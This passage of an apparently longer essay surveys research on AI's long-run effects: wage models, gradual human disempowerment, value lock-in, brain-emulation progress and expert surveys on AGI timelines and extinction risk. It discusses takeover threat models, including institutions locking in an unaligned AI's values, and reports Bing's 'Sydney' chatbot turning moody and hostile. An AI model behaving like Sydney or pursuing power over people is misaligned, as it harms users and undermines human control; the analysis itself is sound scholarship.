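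In Restrepo's model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. Economists often hope that comparative advantage will prevent this, since even a superintelligence would gain by leaving some tasks to others. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, discusses this hope using the common analogy that AI is to humans as humans are to ants. The stronger party might still trade with the weaker, because its own time has better uses. In Restrepo's model, comparative advantage keeps wages above zero, but no bottleneck task is left to humans alone. The number of humans is roughly fixed, so if only they did such a task, the rest of the economy would outgrow them and growth would stall.

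In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the total supply of compute, *H* is the compute needed to replicate everything human workers do, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them. Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which is one half when *Q* equals *H*, 1 per cent when *Q* is 99 times *H*, and falls towards zero as *Q* grows further.

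Wages don't have to fall when workers' share of income does. Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competitive employers must pay them at least that much. Individual workers can still lose if better algorithms suddenly automate the last task that required their skill, because the wage for that skill then drops at once.

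Hanson's model looks harsher than Restrepo's partly because the table above shows only one job becoming cheaper. If machines did every job, food and houses would become cheaper too, and $10,000 would buy more. The real difference between the models is over resources that nobody can make more of. Workers in a zone without AI need fields, and the owner of a data centre may outbid farmers for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if land or anything else is scarce. He expects the problem to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and he shows that the total of wages and rents would still rise. Landowners would benefit, but a tenant who receives no rent could end up poorer.

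Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. In his paper, Restrepo more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. Commenting on the paper in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise how he defines advanced AI in economic terms and note that his predictions concern a world with abundant computing. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

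In both models, almost all income goes to whoever owns the hardware, and AI systems do not take over. Letting uploads legally own themselves would make little difference, because an upload would spend her whole wage on the computer she ran on. Humans could still own every computer, but they might not be able to keep that wealth.

### Losing influence without an AI revolt

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could. They argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and markets also depend on people, which gives ordinary citizens influence even when nobody is trying to use it.

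In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people lose those wages, and firms sell to whoever has money instead.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats its population loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government that taxes AI companies and polices the streets with machines has neither problem. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. These states can often buy the loyalty of elites and the army without giving the public much say.

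The comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so a state that could do without its taxpayers won't necessarily ignore them. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the timing matters. But even the most repressive oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks. AI could remove that need too, and no country has ever been in that position.

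Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, an idea that destroyed the community that believed in it usually disappeared too. AI systems that create and pass on ideas would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the behaviour spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

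They distinguish between two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little influence over government. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't reliably obtain land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because competition could push owners to hand over more decisions.

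Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to protect people from markets, or on voters to keep governments in check, can weaken people's influence elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the economic problem, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion.

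Ownership may not be much protection against losing power. Beren Millidge argues that English landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is a little reassuring, though, because few of those aristocrats starved, which fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

Restrepo's supplementary jobs would not restore much of workers' bargaining power. He defines them as jobs the economy doesn't need more of in order to grow, so a strike by musicians and hotel staff would be unpleasant but would not stop anything essential. He ends his paper by observing that after full automation nobody would miss half of all workers if they stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

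*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that several accounts of this kind, including this one, assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But a society in which millions lose their incomes might riot, elect governments that ban the technology, or become unable to build data centres. Any of these could halt the process before it became irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken such resistance, because a country that gave up AI would fall behind countries that did not. That reply is persuasive if one country acts alone, but much less so if all the major powers could enforce a ban together.

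Another difficulty is that AI systems that really served their owners could warn them about losing control. Someone could ask an assistant whether handing over another decision would leave people with less control in twenty years, and get an honest answer. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that represent people's interests. Good advice wouldn't remove the pressure to compete, but it would make an agreement to limit competition easier to reach. Their paper establishes that humans could lose control without an AI revolt. It doesn't estimate how likely this is, and its evidence is mainly historical comparisons and economic reasoning.

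### How lock-in could stop competition

These forecasts all assume that competition continues. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make it possible to end competition and preserve one set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Human institutions change because their members die and the people who replace them want different things. AI officials would not have to age, and an institution could restore them from a backup if their goals began to shift. It could also store a detailed record of its founders' values, or even minds that hold those values, to consult in new situations.

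Digital storage makes errors very rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that each stored copy of a rule has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and each further pair of copies lowers it more. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the founders wrote a bad rule, or every copy shares the same hidden flaw, majority voting will preserve the mistake.

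The institution would also need to be safe from rivals. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could be if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. It could then prevent competitors from arising. In terms of Lewontin's conditions, it would remove variation among its own officials and stop outside variants from gaining ground.

The institution would preserve the values of whoever held power when it was set up, whether that was a democratic assembly, a dictator or an unaligned AI. Humans could therefore control the far future even as a tiny minority, provided that they set up the institution while they were still in charge. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the physical advantages of software will determine who shapes the future. The institution's permanence also makes a hasty launch more dangerous, because people might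 have no chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

The argument addresses what is technically feasible more than what is likely. *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's own series of essays on why this century may matter more than any other. He calls his main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and reports a critical exchange with Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He then had only some informal notes by Riedel to rely on, so the 2022 paper is a considerable improvement, though it still describes an institution that nobody has built.

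An institution can preserve the wording of its goals more easily than their interpretation. It could keep the words "protect human life" intact for a million years and still have to decide whether an upload counts as human. It could ask stored copies of its founders, but they might disagree, or their answers might depend on how the question is worded. Messages between stars also take years, so a colony could drift far from the original goals before anyone else found out. The founders could send identical officials to every colony, but they would have to trust that those officials stayed identical.

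### Evidence for drift or lock-in

Drift, in which competition keeps changing who holds power and what they value, is more likely if many organisations can build equally capable AI, or if stolen or published copies of it spread beyond anyone's control. One sign would be companies with strict human oversight steadily losing business to companies without it, as Hendrycks predicts. Another would be AI systems whose goals change from version to version even though their developers try to keep them fixed.

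Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. Their account would gain support if all of these rose while elections had less and less effect on policy. Evidence against it would be AI doing most of the work while voters could still change how it was used.

The most important evidence for lock-in would be a reliable way to check an AI system's goals and to show that its successors share them. Without one, even a world government couldn't be sure what it was preserving. Control over the supply of advanced chips, or a treaty that major powers could verify and enforce, would make a single dominant institution more feasible. Military technology that favours defenders would also help, as long as the institution was the one defending.

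Some of the same evidence could support both drift and lock-in. A treaty that slowed competition between companies would reduce drift while it lasted, and might also provide the means for permanent control. Drift could also come before lock-in. If AI companies and states competed for two centuries before one coalition won, that coalition might lock in values that people today would not recognise, because competition would have determined which values survived.

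## What brain emulation experiments and AI progress show about which comes first

Uploads and non-human AI would both have the physical advantages of software, but whichever arrives first could gain an advantage over the other. The first digital minds able to do most human work might acquire most of the computers and set the rules for later minds, perhaps through the kind of lock-in that Finnveden et al. describe. If uploads came first, minds that remember human lives could supervise the building of AI. If AI came first, whoever controlled it, possibly the AI itself, would decide whether uploads got any hardware to run on.

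AI is well ahead of brain emulation so far. AI systems already complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, but nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm.

### Scanning, translating and simulating

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides brain emulation into three steps. The first is to scan a brain in enough detail to see its neurons and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Technicians usually preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, a process that destroys the brain.

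The second step is to turn the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses, and produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. Modellers must then work out how each part behaves, such as how easily a neuron fires and whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.

In the third step, a computer simulates the model, updating every neuron many times a second. The simulated brain also needs a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

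Brain emulation assumes that details below some level don't need to be copied. If neurons and synapses are enough, a model that reproduces them accurately should think and behave like the original without anyone programming its thoughts. If the arrangement of individual molecules matters too, scanners must capture far more. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude that only experiments can settle which details are necessary. They also treat recording a living brain's activity as a separate requirement, because much of a neuron's behaviour can't be determined from a wiring diagram.

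### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with around 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They combined images from several worms, so the diagram doesn't describe any one animal.

Forty years later, modellers can reproduce only some of what the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, simulates a crawling body, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, with no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, connects the two in both directions. Its virtual worm has 136 model neurons and 96 muscles, and zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The modellers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. BAAIWorm includes fewer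 than half of the worm's neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90 per cent for a "whole brain" model.

The worm's neural signals also often differ from what its wiring predicts. Randi and colleagues found this by activating neurons with light and measuring the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differ because neurons also communicate through chemicals that they release outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, a family of such chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them.

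### The fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one adult female fruit fly. The map contains 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has, and 54.5 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but correcting its errors by hand still took about 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used this diagram to simulate the fly's brain in a peer-reviewed study from 2024. Their model neurons add up incoming signals, gradually lose charge, and fire when the charge reaches a threshold. The basic equation for such a neuron is:

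τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*

*V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ its resting voltage, *I* the input from other neurons, and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. The strength of each connection is:

weight = *W* × *s* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of synapses in the connection, and *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it. A connection with 20 excitatory synapses has a weight of 20*W*. *W* is the same throughout the brain and was the only number Shiu's team had to fit. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

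Of the 164 model predictions compared with experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were right. Some of the experiments silenced or activated neurons in living flies. This is good evidence that wiring alone reveals a lot about some behaviours. But feeding and grooming depend on circuits biologists already understood well, and the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. The model also doesn't include learning, hunger or direct electrical connections between neurons.

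In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body, but the model uses only a few of them, to set things like speed and direction. Separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly brain activity affects movement, and what the fly sees has little effect on what it does. The company did not publish a scientific paper or its code with the announcement.

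Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx*, in which a worm's wiring diagram controls a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the output of the worm's neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so convincing walking can't be evidence that the brain model is correct. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved, suggested in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that researchers check whether a randomly wired brain can also make the fly walk. Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

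The journal eLife published Brunton's work with public reviews. The reviewers agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. Her team had not tried a random or shuffled network either. One reviewer noted that the worm's nervous system may have supplied a useful rhythm, since crawling and walking are both repetitive, and suspected that visual navigation would be harder to fake. The sphinx does not undermine Shiu's earlier results, because his team tested the brain model's predictions about particular neurons without a body or a trained leg controller.

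### Mice and humans

In 1979, Francis Crick said it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to providing both. They recorded about 76,000 neurons while a mouse watched film clips, then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices, which five microscopes took about six months to photograph. The images contain more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and about half a billion synapses. Software traced the cells, and people have corrected the tracing for only some of the neurons. The sample is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain.

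The mouse data also show that a model can predict brain activity without copying a brain. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that was trained on the responses of the mouse's neurons to videos and learned to predict their activity without being given their wiring.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
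| Worm | about 300 in the whole body | Complete, in several animals |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete, in a few animals |
| Mouse | about 70 million | About 0.2 per cent, partly corrected |
| Human | about 86 billion | Less than a millionth, barely corrected |

A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest human brain sample whose wiring has been mapped is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons have been fully checked. They put the recent cost of mapping young zebrafish brains at about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human wiring diagram would cost about $8.6 trillion, before allowing for the larger and more complicated neurons of mammals.

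Computing power is less of an obstacle. A team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. But the team built the simulation from general databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

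"Digital twin" projects can have the same limitation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model could learn to predict brain activity well from this data without reproducing the processes that make one person's brain work.

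### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram records which neurons connect, but gives only indirect evidence of how strongly. Shiu's model estimates the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, although two synapses of the same size can differ in their receptors, the molecules that respond to incoming chemicals. Electron microscopes capture little of this molecular detail.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond, so a hungry fly and a well-fed one with the same wiring can react differently to the same drop of sugar. A wiring diagram also records the brain at only one moment, and learning changes synapses. If an otherwise perfect copy of a woman's brain left out the rules by which her synapses change, the upload might recognise her daughter but be unable to remember their conversation the next day.

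Recordings from living brains could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has recorded every signal from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, then using them to infer what nobody can measure in larger ones. This will work only if the rules found in flies and fish also hold in people.

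### Testing whether it is the same mind

Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the internal processes behind them. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

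A good test therefore has to go beyond the data used to build the model. Researchers could silence the same neurons in the animal and the model and compare the effects, or put both in an unfamiliar situation. They could also shuffle the model's wiring. If the shuffled version did just as well, the original wiring would not explain the model's success.

None of this shows whether an emulation copies one individual or is just a good model of the species. Shiu's team, for example, tested their model on flies other than the one whose brain supplied the wiring. Flies would suit a stricter test, because even genetically identical flies have lasting individual preferences for turning left or right. Researchers could record the behaviour of a left-turning fly, scan its brain, and test whether the emulation also turned left and predicted that fly's behaviour better than it predicted its siblings'.

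The stricter test may depend on details that are hard to measure. In *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, Schlegel and colleagues compared two fly brains and found that the strongest connections were largely the same, but that connection strengths overall varied surprisingly widely. One brain had almost twice as many cells of one type as the other in a region needed for learning. A modeller who averaged out such differences might model a typical fly more accurately but fail to reproduce a particular one.

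Family members could ask a human upload about private memories, and psychologists could compare its choices with decisions the person recorded before the scan. But two identical uploads would pass equally well, so no test of this kind can establish that the original person has survived. *Brain emulation roadmap* notes that the 2007 Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's plan avoided philosophical issues, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality.

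How much this matters depends on what people want from uploading. A dying man who hopes to wake up in a computer needs the upload to be him. If the aim is to keep beings with human values in control, an upload that shares his values and judgment might be enough, even if it isn't him.

### How far AI has got

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by their "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. It was about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

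METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A system that fails half the time also needs someone to check its work. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where success is easier to score than in running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

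*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside test with less impressive results. AI agents received research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both sets of results. AI may therefore be much better at carrying out research than at judging whether the answer is right.

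### Why AI will probably come first

These measures can't be compared directly with neuron counts, but the evidence still favours AI by a wide margin. AI developers don't need to know how a brain works or reproduce anybody's memories. They can use any design that performs well, and test it thousands of times a day. Emulation researchers have to copy a particular system whose important parts they haven't yet identified, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

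It was once less obvious that AI would arrive before brain emulation. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that extending known technology could lead to emulation, but did not think the same of AI. Emulation still has the clearer list of steps, but AI has advanced much faster without one. That is a reason not to treat the present order as certain, especially since governments could change it. If they adopted the open-ended AI ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want but allowed brain research to continue, uploads might arrive first. But the ban might also take away AI tools that emulation researchers rely on, and maps of the brain might give AI developers new ideas, so it is hard to speed up or slow down one field without affecting the other.

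If AI came first, it could make uploads arrive sooner. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain to map its wiring would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading of the map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay now puts the whole project at about $100 million over five years, thanks to an AI tracing tool and new ways of enlarging and colouring brain tissue. At the same price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion instead of trillions. These are projections, and nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain for $100 million.

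More capable AI could also design experiments and infer the behaviour of neurons from their structure, but it could not remove every delay. A human brain contains more than a million times as much tissue as the cubic millimetre that Bae's five microscopes took six months to image, and an experiment on how an animal's memories change over a year takes a year. A superintelligence might find ways around such limits, but we can't tell from today's experiments how quickly.

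Uploads could still hold power if AI came first. If AI did what people asked, people could use it to develop uploading, and a government could reserve votes for humans and uploads no matter how little of the economy's work they did. Uploads would need this protection because, by Hanson's reasoning about wages, they would struggle to compete with cheaper AI workers. If people had already lost control of AI, uploads would exist only if the AI had some reason to create them.

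No experiment so far tests what happens to uploads or AI over thousands of years. We can't infer what a human upload would value centuries after the scan from a virtual fly that finds food, nor can we infer from an AI system's 16-hour time horizon who will own the system or whether it will keep obeying its owners. If AI arrives twenty years before the first upload, that lead will matter in the year 10,000 only if someone uses it to make an early advantage permanent, or if it changes which minds survive the competition that follows.

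## What experts forecast and what the public wants

No experiment can measure what will happen centuries from now, so researchers also ask people what they expect. In most of the large surveys, they ask AI experts when AI will match humans and how likely it is to cause a disaster. They rarely ask who should control the future, which is a question about values. Two people might both expect human-level AI by 2040 and put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, yet one might want a ban while the other would be glad for AI to take humanity's place.

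### Early surveys

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked respondents to assume that such AI existed and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

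| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

The overall figure of 18 per cent is a mean, so a few very worried people can raise it a lot. One answer of 90 per cent and four of zero would also average 18 per cent. The survey's figure is also weighted towards the most worried group, which supplied 42 per cent of the replies. Everyone in that group had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted.

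The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The mean date for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and some named very distant ones.

The groups also disagreed about uploads. Of those at the conferences on general intelligence, 46 per cent listed whole brain emulation among the approaches that might contribute most to such AI, while none of the most-cited authors did.

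### Why the forecast dates differ

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest survey, whose answers date from December 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives 2042 as the median year by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. In the 2016 survey, the median was 2061.

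The term is defined more strictly here than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, since machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median answer was 2098.

These two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet respondents put the date for occupations 56 years after the date for tasks. The gap was larger in the 2023 survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of benchmarks when asked about "every task" but picture a robot replacing a particular nurse or plumber when asked about "every occupation".

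The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a third definition. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

| Survey | What AI must be able to do | Median date for an even chance |
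|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional and at no more than five times the cost | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

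The forecasts in the last row assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. On that assumption, the experts' medians give a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Someone who held all these median views would put the overall chance at 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so they would reach even odds between those years.

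Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The panel's AGI need not do physical work and may cost more than a human worker, yet the panel's date for it is later than AI Impacts' date for AI that can do every task. The two groups also have different members, and the panel's members were predicting what a majority of the panel would say. Someone who expects 30 per cent of a panel to call progress rapid is not necessarily giving rapid progress a 30 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found an error involving this kind of question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

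AGI already exists if it is defined loosely enough. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22 per cent said AGI already exists, while 52 per cent said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

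One of the panel's short-term forecasts suggests that the experts may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But this forecast covers only software, and underestimating one year's progress is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2050 are too cautious.

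The panel came closest to forecasting who will hold power when it rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which the rise of humans scores ten. On average, experts gave AI an 11 per cent chance of reaching that level. They thought it most likely to match electricity, which changed almost everything about how people live without taking control from them.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

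AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median in the 2024 survey was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, up from 5 and 16.2 per cent a year earlier. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, cites figures from December 2024 in which a quarter of researchers put the probability at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

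The mean looks almost identical to Müller and Bostrom's 18 per cent, but this doesn't show that expert opinion has been stable. Their respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, while the later question allows that it may never exist.

The wording also combines outcomes that people might judge very differently. It covers both a world where AI kills everyone and one where people live comfortably for millions of years but have permanently lost all power. A researcher who answers 10 per cent may have either in mind. The answer doesn't indicate whether any AI successors would be conscious or live well, so it can't be used to estimate how much value the future would lose.

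Estimates of "catastrophe" differ even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study run by MIT researchers in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But the study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. IDM also cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent.

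Researchers can take extinction seriously and still worry more about other risks. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 per cent of researchers said the risk that AI makes false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

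### Who answers expert surveys

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in 2024, and about 10 per cent replied. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 34 per cent, still a large minority.

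Grace has tried to prevent this bias by obscuring the topic in her invitations, paying respondents and sending many reminders (Grace 2025, *FAQ*). In 2023, 15 per cent of those invited replied, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. She also randomly assigns respondents different versions of the question. That year, all three versions produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent, which suggests that small changes in wording did not drive the result.

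Choosing respondents less carefully can change the answer greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a public event at Harvard University that used a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' question. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, and the paper attributes the difference from AI Impacts' result partly to who chose to attend.

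Selection can also make a survey too optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI researchers may be unusually hopeful about their own field. The AI Impacts survey probably has too few respondents from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe, and there is no record of past AI takeovers to check their estimates against.

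### What the public expects

Many Americans expect a disaster too. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 US adults about AI for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Among those who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

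About two-thirds of respondents in a September 2026 poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Someone can see a moderate risk of an event and still think it unlikely, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that fear had grown.

The public expects slower progress than experts do but is less hopeful about the results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2037, against 2030 for experts. Only 42 per cent of the public thought AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. These are predictions, and people who make the same prediction can want different things. A person who expects AI to destroy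 humanity might want to ban it, or might think a ban is hopeless and want the medical advances AI could bring before then.

### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Experiments on moral judgement come closer to what people value. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public in Britain and the United States, and some British students, to compare three outcomes:

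- no catastrophe;
- a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, after which humanity can recover;
- a catastrophe that kills everyone.

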